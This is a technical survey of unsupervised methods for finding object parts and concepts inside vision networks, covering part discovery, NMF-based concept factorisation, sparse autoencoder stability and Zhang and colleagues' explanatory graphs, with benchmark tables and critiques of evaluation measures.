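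They also examined the visual concepts that were not the best match for any part. Many had a low AP for each individual part but a much higher AP for a set of two to four parts. One, for example, responded to both the side and front windows of cars. AP would probably have risen somewhat anyway, because a larger set gives a detector more correct answers and there are many sets to choose from. Overall, most visual concepts covered one to four similar-looking parts. Others responded to the background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes or railway tracks under trains, and a few had no obvious meaning.

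These four methods differ in purpose as well as in the labels they need:

| Method | Labels used to find parts | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues | Part annotations, or object boxes in the variants without them | Better recognition |
| Xiao and colleagues | Image labels | Better recognition |
| Simon and Rodner | Image labels | Better recognition |
| Wang and colleagues | Image labels and object boxes, used to crop the vehicles | Explaining the network |

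Each method also relied on image labels, because the CNN was originally trained on them. Wang and colleagues used part annotations as well, but only to test the clusters and identify the best one for each part.

### Part discovery in 2025 and 2026

Most recent methods start from self-supervised vision transformers, so even the underlying network is trained without image labels. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, represents each patch by a vector and combines information from all the patches in every layer. DINO, a widely used family of these models, is trained to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph. The resulting vectors for an object part, such as a bird's wing, are similar across images. In 2021, Amir and colleagues clustered these vectors to find parts, much as Wang and colleagues had clustered CNN responses.

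In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (2026), Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues attribute the blurred outlines of these parts to the square patches. In a sample of about 26,000 patches, 22 per cent covered more than one part, and vectors near a boundary were harder to assign. Their method, Part-DINO, divides the object into small regions along edges in the image, averages the DINO vectors within each region, and clusters the averages. It needs no training of its own, but it uses another model, SAM 3, to separate the object from the background. This separation matters, because adding SAM masks to the 2021 method also improved its results considerably.

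*Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MPAE, a model trained on top of a frozen vision transformer. MPAE hides 90 per cent of an image's patches, fills each gap with a mixture of learned vectors, one for each part and one for the background, and is trained to restore the hidden patches. Restoration works better when each part's vector fills areas that look alike, so training pushes the parts towards the object's real contours. MPAE requires each part to appear only somewhere in a small group of images, rather than in every image as earlier methods often did, so it can handle mixed categories and images where some parts aren't visible.

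The table compares these methods on CUB200-2011 with 16 parts. It includes PDiscoFormer, a 2024 method that learns parts while training to recognise species. Position error is the distance between a discovered part's centre and a landmark, as a percentage of image size. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how well the discovered parts predict the annotated ones. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures whether pairs of points in the same annotated part are also in the same discovered part, corrected for chance. NMI and ARI have a maximum of 100.

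| Method | Labels used to find parts | Position error | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | Species | 5.74 | 73.4 | 55.8 |
| Amir and colleagues, with SAM masks | None | 4.87 | 56.9 | 35.1 |
| Part-DINO | None | 4.35 | 65.5 | 46.0 |
| MPAE | None | 5.14 | 79.0 | 66.6 |

On this test, a method without labels does better than one that uses species labels, but the best method depends on the measure. Results on other images are less consistent. On the CelebA face dataset, Part-DINO's ARI for 16 parts was only 25.2, compared with 60.3 for MPAE.

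A model can also score well without finding parts. When Xia and colleagues removed the constraint that keeps parts distinct, NMI for eight parts on PartImageNet, a dataset with many categories, rose from 33.5 to 55.7, and ARI rose too. But in some cases the model no longer divided objects into parts and only separated them from the background. As with visual concepts in 2015, users of Part-DINO or MPAE must choose the number of parts in advance, and the parts have no names.

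Another approach changes the transformer so that it forms groups during training. *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (Yang, Neskovic and colleagues, 2026) routes all exchange between patches through a small number of extra vectors called registers. The model is trained with DINO's usual objective and no part labels, and individual registers come to match regions that resemble heads, wings or wheels. Averaged over five collections, these regions overlapped with annotated ones by 12 points more than those from the best earlier method. However, the comparison was between 192 registers and 33 groups, and the measure favours finer divisions because it lets several discovered regions match the same annotated one. With 33 of each, the gain was about 10 points.

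### Are the discovered parts the ones a classifier uses?

As with labelled filters and concept vectors, finding a part doesn't prove that a classifier uses it. In a transformer, the vector for a patch on a bird's head also carries information from the rest of the image. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested how much this matters for classifiers that explain their decisions by parts. When they processed each part separately, so that its vectors could contain nothing from outside it, accuracy on CUB200-2011 fell by 33 percentage points for PDiscoFormer and by 82 for ProtoViT.

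Unfamiliar input could explain some of this drop, but retraining the models on isolated parts only partly reversed it. A second test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers painted over a part with a uniform colour, existing models still assigned it 75 to 95 per cent of its original evidence.

Tomczyk and colleagues then built a classifier that adds up evidence from isolated parts and pairs of parts. It finds the parts without part annotations or boxes, though it uses image labels. The rank correlation between the effects its explanations predicted for removing a part and the actual effects was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other methods. Parts found in CNNs may need the same removal test, because filters high in the network have large receptive fields. The 2014 and 2015 methods tested where filters responded and whether the parts improved recognition, but not whether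 the evidence came from the parts themselves.

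## Can a layer's activations be factored into concepts without labels?

Wang and colleagues clustered a layer's activations, assigning each position exactly one visual concept. This works badly when a position's receptive field covers two concepts, such as a cat's head and the paw it rests on. Matrix factorisation also needs no concept labels, but it lets a position contain several concepts in different amounts.

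### Directions and amounts

The method starts by listing the activations of all filters at every position of every image. Each position becomes one row of a matrix A, with one column per filter. For 100 images, a layer with 512 filters and feature maps of 14 by 14 positions gives 19,600 rows and 512 columns. The method then approximates A by the product of two much smaller matrices:

A ≈ WH

Each of the k rows of H is a direction, a typical pattern of activation across the filters. W gives the amount of each direction at each position. The user chooses k, and an algorithm alternately adjusts W and H to reduce the squared error ‖A − WH‖². In non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), W and H cannot contain negative numbers.

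Suppose that a layer has three filters. The first responds to both the heads and the legs of cats, the second only to heads and the third only to legs. With the directions (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2), NMF can reproduce these activations exactly:

| Position | Activations | Amount of direction 1 | Amount of direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, head | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Image 1, leg | (1, 0, 2) | 0 | 1 |
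| Image 2, head resting on a leg | (3, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Image 2, wall | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The first filter is still mixed, but direction 1 stands for heads and direction 2 for legs. Arranging each column of amounts back into grids gives a heat map of the concept for every image. A direction is therefore a concept vector that nobody had to define in advance, although a person still has to look at the heat maps to name it.

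Principal component analysis, an older technique, minimises the same error but allows negative numbers. It might describe a head as a lot of one direction minus some of another, which makes either direction hard to interpret alone. NMF can't subtract, and it suits most CNNs because they replace negative activations with zero.

### From single photographs to sets of images

Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann (2017), in *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, factored the last convolutional layer of VGG-19 separately for each photograph. Their version of NMF minimises

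½‖A − WH‖² + γλ(‖W‖₁ + ‖H‖₁) + ½γ(1 − λ)(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²)

The second term sums the entries of both matrices, which pushes small entries to zero, while the third discourages large entries. The constant γ sets the strength of these penalties, and λ sets the balance between them.

Each photograph was factorised separately, so the first factor in one had no connection to the first factor in another. To link factors across photographs, Kolouri and colleagues located the blobs in each heat map, averaged the activations of five layers over each blob's patch of the image, and clustered these averages. Some clusters showed car wheels, legs or hats. On a collection of car photographs, others showed headlights, grilles and emblems.

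They tested the clusters by giving a classifier a record of which ones each photograph contained, in addition to the CNN's own features. They didn't compare the clusters with annotated parts. Adding the clusters raised accuracy from 85.2 to 91.5 per cent on six ImageNet categories and from 62.5 to 73.2 per cent on 196 car models. But the clusters came from five layers, while the CNN's own features came only from its last, so part of the gain may come from the extra layers. With three ResNets, the gain on the six categories was less than one percentage point.

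Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, factored the activations from a whole set of images together, so a direction has the same meaning in every image. Kolouri and colleagues had applied NMF to a trained network's activations a year earlier, though Collins and colleagues believed they were the first. Their paper appeared a month after the explainer network, so the two are parallel attempts at the same problem.

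To test the method on PASCAL-Part, Collins and colleagues factored about 140 images of each animal into three directions, then looked at five of the images to name the directions. The table compares the method's IoU, in per cent, with that of a model trained on part annotations. The results in the last column include an extra step that fits the heat maps to edges in the photograph.

| Part | Model trained on parts | Deep Feature Factorization | With refined outlines |
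|---|---|---|---|
| Cow: head | 41.6 | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| Cow: neck and torso | 61.0 | 59.5 | 58.9 |
| Cow: legs | 31.0 | 21.6 | 24.6 |
| Horse: head | 47.2 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| Horse: neck and torso | 66.7 | 54.8 | 53.2 |
| Horse: legs | 38.2 | 28.9 | 28.8 |

The results for cows are impressive for a method that never used an outlined part, but those for horses are clearly worse. Results on whole objects are also uneven. With one direction and refined outlines, the method reached an IoU of 76 on a set of elephant photographs, compared with 75 for the best earlier method. On photographs of gymnasts, it reached 52, compared with 94 for the best earlier method.

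Some of the low scores may come from how Collins and colleagues drew the outlines. They kept the strongest quarter of a factor's heat-map values across the image set, regardless of the part's size. Under this rule, a part that covers 5 per cent of the total image area can't reach an IoU above 20 per cent. One factor consistently located the wheels of aeroplanes but scored poorly, which they attributed to the coarse heat map.

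In other tests, they matched factors to parts automatically, which made the scoring more lenient. They labelled each factor with every part that it covered by more than half, then measured its overlap with those parts combined. One bird factor was labelled "beak/eye/head/neck/torso", so its IoU of 30 per cent doesn't mean that it isolated any one of those parts.

### How many factors?

For the gymnasts, a single factor covered most of the body. Two factors separated the midsection from the limbs, three separated arms from legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. Collins and colleagues took this as evidence that the CNN's features form a hierarchy, with limbs inside the body and arms inside the limbs. It may be, but NMF is run separately for each k, so the factors for k = 3 need not subdivide those for k = 2. Collins and colleagues also warn that a single factor may cover the background instead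 of the object.

With three factors for motorbikes, one covered the top half of wheels and another the bottom half. With four, a factor for riders appeared, since people were in 60 per cent of the photographs. The number of factors, k, therefore determines whether a wheel counts as one part or two. Agreement with annotated parts was usually best with three to five factors, but this partly reflects how finely the annotators had divided the objects. If they had labelled ankles and thighs separately, a larger k would probably have done better.

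Kolouri and colleagues instead chose k so that the factors would reproduce 95 per cent of the variation in the activations. This took seven factors for the ImageNet categories and five for the cars. The criterion needs no labels, but it doesn't measure whether the factors are parts. In the cat example, the best single direction, about (2.4, 1, 0.8), mixes heads and legs but still reproduces 85 per cent of the sum of squared activations.

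Adding factors can reduce the error even if they don't correspond to anything a person could name. A small error shows that W and H have kept most of the information in the strong activations. It is less informative about weak activations, which hardly affect a sum of squares but may affect the classification. To find out what the approximation has lost, one can replace A with WH and run the rest of the network on it, much as Zhang and colleagues test their explainer's reconstruction.

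### Why the factors are often parts, but needn't be

An NMF direction that combined heads with legs would add leg activations wherever there was a head, and no other direction could subtract them. NMF therefore tends to separate things that occur separately, but this depends on the data. *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (Hoyer, 2004) illustrated this with the pixels of face photographs. NMF produced mouths, noses and eyes from one collection, but patterns covering the whole face from another in which the faces were less well aligned.

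Hoyer recovered parts from the second collection by requiring each pattern to be sparse, with most of its entries close to zero. When the amounts were made sparse instead, on the first collection, each face had to be built from only a few patterns, so the patterns became whole faces. Non-negativity alone doesn't determine whether the patterns are parts or whole faces.

Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, proved that NMF finds the true parts if every image is a sum of parts, each part in each of its positions has a pixel that belongs to nothing else, and the images include every combination of positions. They tested this on 256 drawings of a swimmer with four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF recovered all 16 limb positions, but several of them included a faint copy of the torso. The torso was in every drawing,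 so nothing in the data showed that it was separate from the limbs.

They also showed that NMF has many exact solutions if none of the data values are zero. Suppose heads produce the activations (3, 2, 1) and legs produce (1, 1, 2). These two directions reproduce the data perfectly. The directions (2.5, 1.5, 0) and (1, 1, 2) also do, if each head is represented as one unit of the first plus half a unit of the second. The heat map for "legs" would then light up on every head, even though the reconstruction error would still be zero.

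These results concern pixels and apply to activations only by analogy, with a filter that responds to one concept corresponding to a pixel that belongs to one part. A few mixed filters do no harm if each concept also has a filter of its own, as in the first cat example, but this isn't guaranteed in a layer where nearly every filter is mixed. The factorisation of activations also ignores position, because reordering the rows of A changes nothing. Position therefore can't help it distinguish a left eye from a right one, and it can produce a direction for grass or fur as easily as one for heads.

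### Concepts for one category: ACE and CRAFT

Collins and colleagues located concepts but did not test whether the classifier used them. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) addressed this with ACE, which combines clustering with the TCAV score. ACE divides each of 50 images of a category into 15, 50 and 80 segments along colour boundaries, to capture objects, parts and textures. It enlarges every segment to full image size, runs it through the CNN, and groups the activations into 25 clusters. It keeps the 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre and discards clusters that are too small or come from only a few images. TCAV then estimates how much each remaining cluster matters for the category.

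Thirty people tried to find the odd one out among six images, five of which showed the same concept. They succeeded 99 per cent of the time with ACE's concepts and 97 per cent with hand-labelled ones from Broden. Discarding the outlying segments must have made the task easier. When people described a concept in one word, 56 per cent on average chose the most common word or a synonym, so they found it easier to recognise the clusters than to name them.

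The concepts also affected the network's output. Removing the five most important ones made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had got right. Unexpectedly, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball for the basketball category, and Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. They also pasted segments of a category's four top concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 categories, the network classified more than 80 per cent of these collages correctly.

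ACE sometimes returned the same concept more than once. For example, it listed calm, wavy and shiny sea as three concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network distinguishes them or the clustering had split one concept. ACE also assigns each segment to only one cluster, as does the method of Wang and colleagues.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) returned to NMF for this reason. It takes random crops from the images the network assigns to a category, including misclassified ones, and averages each feature map over each crop. NMF then factors these averages into 25 directions. If a direction seems to mix several concepts, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops where it is strongest and factors their activations in an earlier layer, where the concepts may still be separate.

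To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records how the network's output changes. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts were fixed. If the output were 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random numbers for two concepts, the variances of the two terms would be in the ratio 9 to 1, so the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. Unlike TCAV's gradient, the index takes large changes in a concept into account. In tests that removed or restored concepts in order of importance, the Sobol ranking identified influential concepts better than TCAV's did.

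Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped people predict a network's decisions on new images. A score of 1 means people predicted as well as those who saw no explanations.

| Task | Best heat map of important pixels | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a biased network | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| Leaves of different plants | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Red foxes and kit foxes | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

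CRAFT helped a great deal with the biased network, but on leaves its advantage over heat maps was tiny. On foxes, people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation. The finer concepts from earlier layers improved results modestly. Experts picked out the odd crop 74.8 per cent of the time with these concepts and 70.2 per cent with the original ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Non-experts improved from 61.1 to 67.0 per cent. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that NMF may have several solutions, though their results varied little between runs.

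Later work has applied the same factorisation to other networks. *Segmentation by Factorization* (2024) uses it to outline tissue in pathology images, including with vision transformers.

### More directions than filters

CRAFT describes a category with 25 directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from a large collection of images, often many more than the layer has filters. An SAE is a small network that translates an activation vector a into a list of amounts z and then rebuilds a from them:

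z = max(0, aE + b)

loss = ‖a − zD‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The rows of D are the directions, so z and D correspond to W and H. Training adjusts E, b and D. The second term of the loss penalises large amounts, so most amounts become zero. The directions usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the amounts smaller. The TopK version drops this term and keeps only a fixed number of the largest amounts. A layer with 512 filters might have 4,096 directions, with only 32 active at any position.

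An SAE's amounts, like NMF's, can't be negative, but its directions can contain negative numbers, as Net2Vec's concept vectors can. An SAE computes the amounts in a single step, whereas NMF solves a small optimisation problem for each new image. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that this simplicity lets SAEs train on billions of activation vectors, far more than classical methods of this kind can handle.

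*Archetypal SAE* (2025) found that SAEs reconstructed the activations of vision models better than classical methods did at the same level of sparsity, but that their directions changed more between training runs. The study trained a TopK SAE four times on DINOv2, a successor to DINO, using the same data but a different random starting point each time. The similarity between the resulting sets of directions was about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical sets.

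A common way to calculate such a figure is to match each direction from one run with the most similar direction from another and average the cosine similarities. If one run gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other gives (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the highest similarities are 1 and 0.8, and their average is 0.9. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the directions recur exactly and half have no counterpart, or that all recur only roughly. Either way, a direction named "wing" in one run may be missing from the next.

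*Archetypal SAE* tried to fix this by building every direction from averages of real activation vectors, and reported that its directions were about as stable as those of classical methods, with no loss in reconstruction. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes the stability result because all the archetypal runs in the original comparison started from the same directions, so they could end up alike even if training didn't make them converge. A fair test would start the runs from different directions and check whether they converge. *Aligned Training* (2026) repeats this criticism but bases it on concurrent work by its own authors, so it isn't independent confirmation.

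Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute this inconsistency to computing the amounts in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, goes back to solving an optimisation problem for each activation vector. In four settings with vision and language models, its directions were 17.6 per cent more consistent between runs than the average for six kinds of SAE, and its amounts were 35.9 per cent more consistent. The gains over the best of the six must be smaller.

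Longer training doesn't remove the problem either, at least in language models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion activation vectors and still found a substantial group of directions that did not recur. Stability also depends on how many directions can be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 per cent of directions were stable with a limit of 64, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. Statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which directions would recur, so it may be possible to identify the unstable ones without repeating the training.

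Such a check is needed even when a direction has a convincing label. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that automatic methods could produce plausible explanations for directions that appeared in only one run.

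## How does an explanatory graph split one filter into several parts?

Factoring a layer's activations ignores their positions, although position is often the easiest way to tell a cat's head from its leg. The explanatory graph, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses position to divide one filter's activations among several candidate parts. Simon and Rodner's earlier constellation model also used relative positions, but it reduced each filter to one point per image, so it couldn't separate two parts that activate the same filter.

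The graph has one layer for each convolutional layer it explains. Each node represents one candidate part within one filter, so a filter that responds to heads and legs should have separate nodes for them. Edges link a node to nodes in the layer above whose positions relative to it stay much the same from image to image. As in the constellation model, a stable arrangement indicates a real part. For example, a filter's activation peak at a cat's ear should appear beside other filters' responses to the face in every photograph.

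### Dividing up the activations

The method treats each activation as a count. An activation of 6 is like six marks on a map at the same point, and a negative activation is like none. A mixture model then assumes that each mark comes from one of several sources, which are the filter's candidate parts and a noise source for background and texture. The probability of one filter's feature map X is

P(X) = Πₓ P(pₓ)^F(x)

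P(pₓ) = Σᵥ P(v) · P(pₓ | v)

Here pₓ is the position of activation x and F(x) is its count. The sum covers the filter's candidate parts and the noise source, which all have the same prior probability P(v). Learning adjusts the nodes to make the feature maps of all the training images as probable as possible.

For the noise source, P(pₓ | v) is the same small constant everywhere. For a candidate part, it depends on the M nodes linked to it in the layer above:

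P(pₓ | v) = γ Πᵤ Normal(pₓ; μᵥ − μᵤ + pᵤ, σᵤ²)^(1/M)

The constants μᵥ and μᵤ are the usual positions of node v and a linked node u, and pᵤ is the position the method found for u in this image. The position of each linked node therefore gives a predicted position for v, at its usual displacement from u, and the probability falls off around that point as a normal distribution with variance σᵤ². The exponent 1/M averages the predictions from the linked nodes, and the factor γ only scales the result.

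Suppose that a filter responds to both heads and legs, and that its two nodes have one linked node each. Horizontal positions are enough for the example, as fractions of the image's width:

| Node | Usual position | Linked node's usual position | Linked node's position in this image | Expected position in this image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Leg | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

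The cat stands slightly further right than usual, and both expected positions have moved with it. Suppose the filter's feature map has peaks at 0.36, 0.84 and 0.60. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and a noise constant of 0.1, the model assigns 99 per cent of the first peak to the head node and 99 per cent of the second to the leg node. It assigns almost all of the third to noise because that peak is five standard deviations from either expected position.

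The model uses every positive activation, so it can explain weak responses that Network Dissection's threshold would discard. But the nodes of one filter differ only in position, so they can't distinguish a cat's face in one photograph from a dog's face at the same place in another. The main experiments largely avoided this problem because Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each classifier to separate a single category from background images.

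### Learning from the top layer down

A node's expected position depends on nodes in the layer above, so Zhang and colleagues start with the highest layer and work down. The large parts in high layers then help to sort out the smaller shapes in low ones. Within each layer, the procedure is a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning the data to sources and adjusting the sources to fit their data:

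1. Give every node a random usual position and no real links.
2. For every activation in every training image, calculate the share that each node accounts for, given the current positions and links.
3. Move each node's usual position towards the activations it accounts for. Larger shares and stronger activations pull harder.
4. For each node, search greedily for the M nodes in the layer above that make the feature maps most probable.
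5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 20 rounds in all.
6. In each image, place each node at the position in its filter's feature map where F(x) · P(pₓ | v) is highest. The next layer down uses these placements as its pᵤ.

The top layer has nothing above it, so each of its nodes has a normal distribution around a fixed point in the image. This works only because Zhang and colleagues cropped the images to the animal. Even in these crops, left-facing and right-facing birds have their heads on opposite sides, so a top-layer filter that detects heads would probably need two nodes.

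For VGG-16, the graph covered the ninth, tenth, twelfth and thirteenth convolutional layers. Each filter in the lower two layers had 40 nodes, and each filter in the upper two had 20. With 512 filters per layer, the graph had 61,440 nodes. Each node below the top layer had 15 links. Zhang and colleagues also built three-layer graphs for ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and the encoder of a VAE-GAN, a model that generates images.

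The number of nodes per filter is set in advance, so it doesn't show how many parts the filter responds to. A filter that responds to two parts still gets 20 or 40 nodes. Several of these nodes may settle on the same part, and others may fit activations that should have been assigned to noise. To deal with this, the experiments kept only the highest-scoring nodes.

### Do the nodes keep to one part?

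In one test, people looked at the images where a node scored highest and counted how many showed the same part. These images accounted for about 30 per cent of each node's total score. Zhang and colleagues report that the nodes represented parts much more clearly than single filters did. One version of the comparison favours the graph, because it averages over all the filters in a layer but only over an equal number of top-scoring nodes, which in VGG-16 is one node in forty.

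The other test needed no human judgement. Location instability measures how much the distance between a detection and each of three landmarks varies across images:

location instability = (SD(d_head) + SD(d_back) + SD(d_tail)) / 3

Each d is a distance divided by the image's diagonal, and SD is its standard deviation across images. Zhang and colleagues treat a low SD as a sign that a node responds to the same part each time. The table gives their results for birds from CUB200-2011.

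| CNN | Single filters | Graph nodes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.1944 | 0.1066 |

On an image 224 pixels square, VGG-16 improves from about 44 pixels to about 20. The filters selected by Simon and colleagues' 2014 method scored 0.2291, and an older method for finding distinctive image patches scored 0.1341.

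The way Zhang and colleagues chose the detections probably explains some of the difference. They took the 500 highest-scoring nodes and, for each node, the 20 images where it scored highest. A node's score is its activation multiplied by P(pₓ | v), so it is higher when the activation lies in a likely position for that node. They ranked filters by activation alone, which gave filters no such advantage. The 500 nodes were also less than 1 per cent of the nodes in the VGG-16 graph, whereas 500 filters would be nearly 12 per cent of VGG-16's filters even if every layer were eligible.

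### A detector that always chooses the centre

Location instability has a more basic weakness, which is that a detector can score well without detecting anything. Suppose a bird's head, back and tail lie along a line in two photographs, with the back at the centre of each crop. The head is 0.30 from the centre in the first photograph and 0.20 in the second, where the bird has drawn its head in. The tail is 0.40 from the centre on the opposite side in both.

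| Detector | Distances to head | Distances to back | Distances to tail | Location instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always marks the centre of the crop | 0.30, 0.20 | 0, 0 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.017 |
| Always marks the head | 0, 0 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.033 |

For the head detector, the three standard deviations are 0, 0.05 and 0.05, which average 0.033. It finds the head perfectly both times, yet its score is twice as bad as that of the centre detector, which ignores the photograph. This is because when the head moves, two of the head detector's distances to the landmarks change, but only one of the centre detector's does.

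Zhang and colleagues did not include a centre detector in their comparison, but a rough estimate is possible. No point in an image is more than 0.5 diagonals from the centre. If a landmark's distance from the centre varied evenly between 0.1 and 0.4, its standard deviation would be 0.087. Even the full range from 0 to 0.5 would give 0.144. A centre detector would therefore probably beat the single filters in VGG-16, and might come close to the graph nodes for the ResNets. It would be less likely to match the graph nodes' 0.0638 for VGG-16.

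The explanatory graph is biased towards fixed positions. A top-layer node matches activations near a fixed point in the crop, and lower nodes take their expected positions from the nodes above. Some of the improvement over single filters could come from this bias, whatever the filters detect. A good control would apply the same procedure to feature maps shuffled between images, to show how low the score can get without any real parts.

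The measure also ignores direction. This is partly an advantage, since a good head detector shouldn't be penalized when a bird faces the other way. But if the three landmarks lie on a straight line, a point above the line has the same distances to all three as its mirror image below. A detector that marked a branch above the bird in one photograph and a leaf at the mirror-image point below it in the next could therefore get a perfect score of 0. A bird's head, back and tail are often close to a line, so the third landmark may do little to rule out such errors.

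### Finding heads from three labelled examples

A stricter test is whether the nodes can locate a part that people have named. Zhang and colleagues built the graph without part annotations, then used three annotated heads per category to connect its nodes to the word "head". They did this with an And-Or graph, a structure whose "or" nodes choose among alternatives and whose "and" nodes combine components:

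- **Named part (or):** the head takes the form of whichever of three templates fits the image best. Each template comes from one annotated example.
- **Template (and):** each template combines evidence from many nodes of the explanatory graph.
- **Graph node (or):** each graph node chooses the best position in its filter's feature map.
- **Activation:** the bottom level consists of the individual activations.

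To build a template, the method ranks the graph nodes by their score on the annotated image and their closeness to the annotated head, and keeps the best. In a new photograph, each of these nodes gives an estimate of the head's position. For example, if a node was slightly to the right of the annotated head, its estimate is a point slightly to the node's left. The template's estimate is the average of its nodes' estimates, and the method uses the estimate from the template with the highest total score.

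The error in the next table is the distance between the estimated and annotated centres of the head, divided by the object's diagonal. The ImageNet animals come from 30 categories, and Zhang and colleagues annotated their heads themselves. Every method used the same three annotated heads per category. Fast R-CNN is an object detector that scores candidate boxes, and the version shown had first learned to detect the whole animal from many object boxes.

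| Method | CUB200-2011 | PASCAL-Part | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph | 0.0862 | 0.177 | 0.125 |
| Filters selected as in Simon and colleagues | 0.2333 | 0.260 | 0.225 |
| Linear classifier on CNN features | 0.3120 | 0.244 | 0.184 |
| Fast R-CNN | 0.4131 | 0.303 | 0.246 |

The explanatory graph had the lowest average error on all three collections, but Simon and colleagues' method did better on the cows in PASCAL-Part, with an error of 0.220 compared with 0.258 for the graph.

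The gap between 0.0862 and 0.4131 is due more to Fast R-CNN's need for labels than to the graph. Three labelled heads are far too few to train Fast R-CNN's millions of weights. Guessing the centre of the crop would probably have given an error smaller than 0.41, since even the middle of a square crop's side is only 0.35 from the centre.

In an earlier study, the gap narrowed quickly with more labels. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning*, built And-Or graphs directly from a CNN's activations, using part annotations to choose which ones to include. They compared these graphs with Fast R-CNN using three and then twelve annotated heads. The last two rows of the table give the share of heads whose estimated box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated one.

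| Test on heads | And-Or graph, 3 labels | And-Or graph, 12 labels | Fast R-CNN, 3 labels | Fast R-CNN, 12 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200-2011, error | 0.1115 | 0.0758 | 0.4131 | 0.2245 |
| PASCAL-Part, IoU of at least 0.5 | 29.2% | 34.6% | 15.5% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet animals, IoU of at least 0.5 | 40.1% | 55.0% | 31.9% | 53.6% |

With twelve labels, Fast R-CNN had almost caught up with the And-Or graph on the box measure, although it still located the centres of birds' heads much less accurately. With hundreds of labels, it might well have overtaken the graph. The results therefore support using these graphs when labels are very scarce, which was the purpose of the 2016 study. The study gave the example of teaching a robot to grasp a cup by the handle without first annotating many cups.

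Good localisation also doesn't prove that each node represents one part. Each template combined 10 per cent of the graph's nodes for birds, which is about 6,100 in VGG-16, and 40 per cent for the animals in PASCAL-Part. An average over thousands of nodes can be accurate even if many of them are unreliable, as long as their errors largely cancel out. The test does show that the nodes' positions carry useful information about where the head is, which location instability can't show.

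### Did part annotations help to find the nodes?

The 2016 And-Or graphs and the explanatory graph both use three annotations to locate a head. The And-Or graphs also use these annotations to search the CNN for useful patterns, while the explanatory graph has already found its nodes without supervision.

In the supervised version, a pattern is a small region of one filter's feature map, and the strongest response may shift within that region from image to image. The search favours patterns that respond strongly on the annotated animals, predict the position of the annotated part and appear regularly in photographs without part annotations. Each template had about 4,600 patterns on average, drawn from nine layers of VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues also mention And-Or graphs that the same group learned from people's answers to questions, which is another way to supply a small amount of supervision.

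| Method of finding patterns | CUB200-2011 | PASCAL-Part | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| With part annotations | 0.0915 | 0.1767 | 0.1344 |
| Without part annotations | 0.0862 | 0.1765 | 0.1250 |

The supervised method did no better than the unsupervised one on any of the three collections, and on PASCAL-Part their results were practically identical. But the supervised method had only three annotated examples to guide its search, so the comparison doesn't show what a few hundred would have added at this stage.

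The supervised method's error on birds is also uncertain. For heads with three annotations, the 2016 study reported 0.1115 and the later paper reported 0.0915, although the results for Fast R-CNN and several other methods were the same in both. The supervised method may have had different settings in the later comparison. The explanatory graph's error of 0.0862 is lower than either figure.

*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, repeated the earlier figures for location instability and distance and added results for bounding boxes. The explanatory graph reached an IoU of at least 0.5 on 20.3 per cent of heads in PASCAL-Part and 39.1 per cent of those in the ImageNet animals. The supervised And-Or graph, again with three annotations, had reached 29.2 and 40.1 per cent in 2016. On PASCAL-Part, the supervised method was clearly better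 at outlining the head with a box, although the two were equally good at locating its centre.

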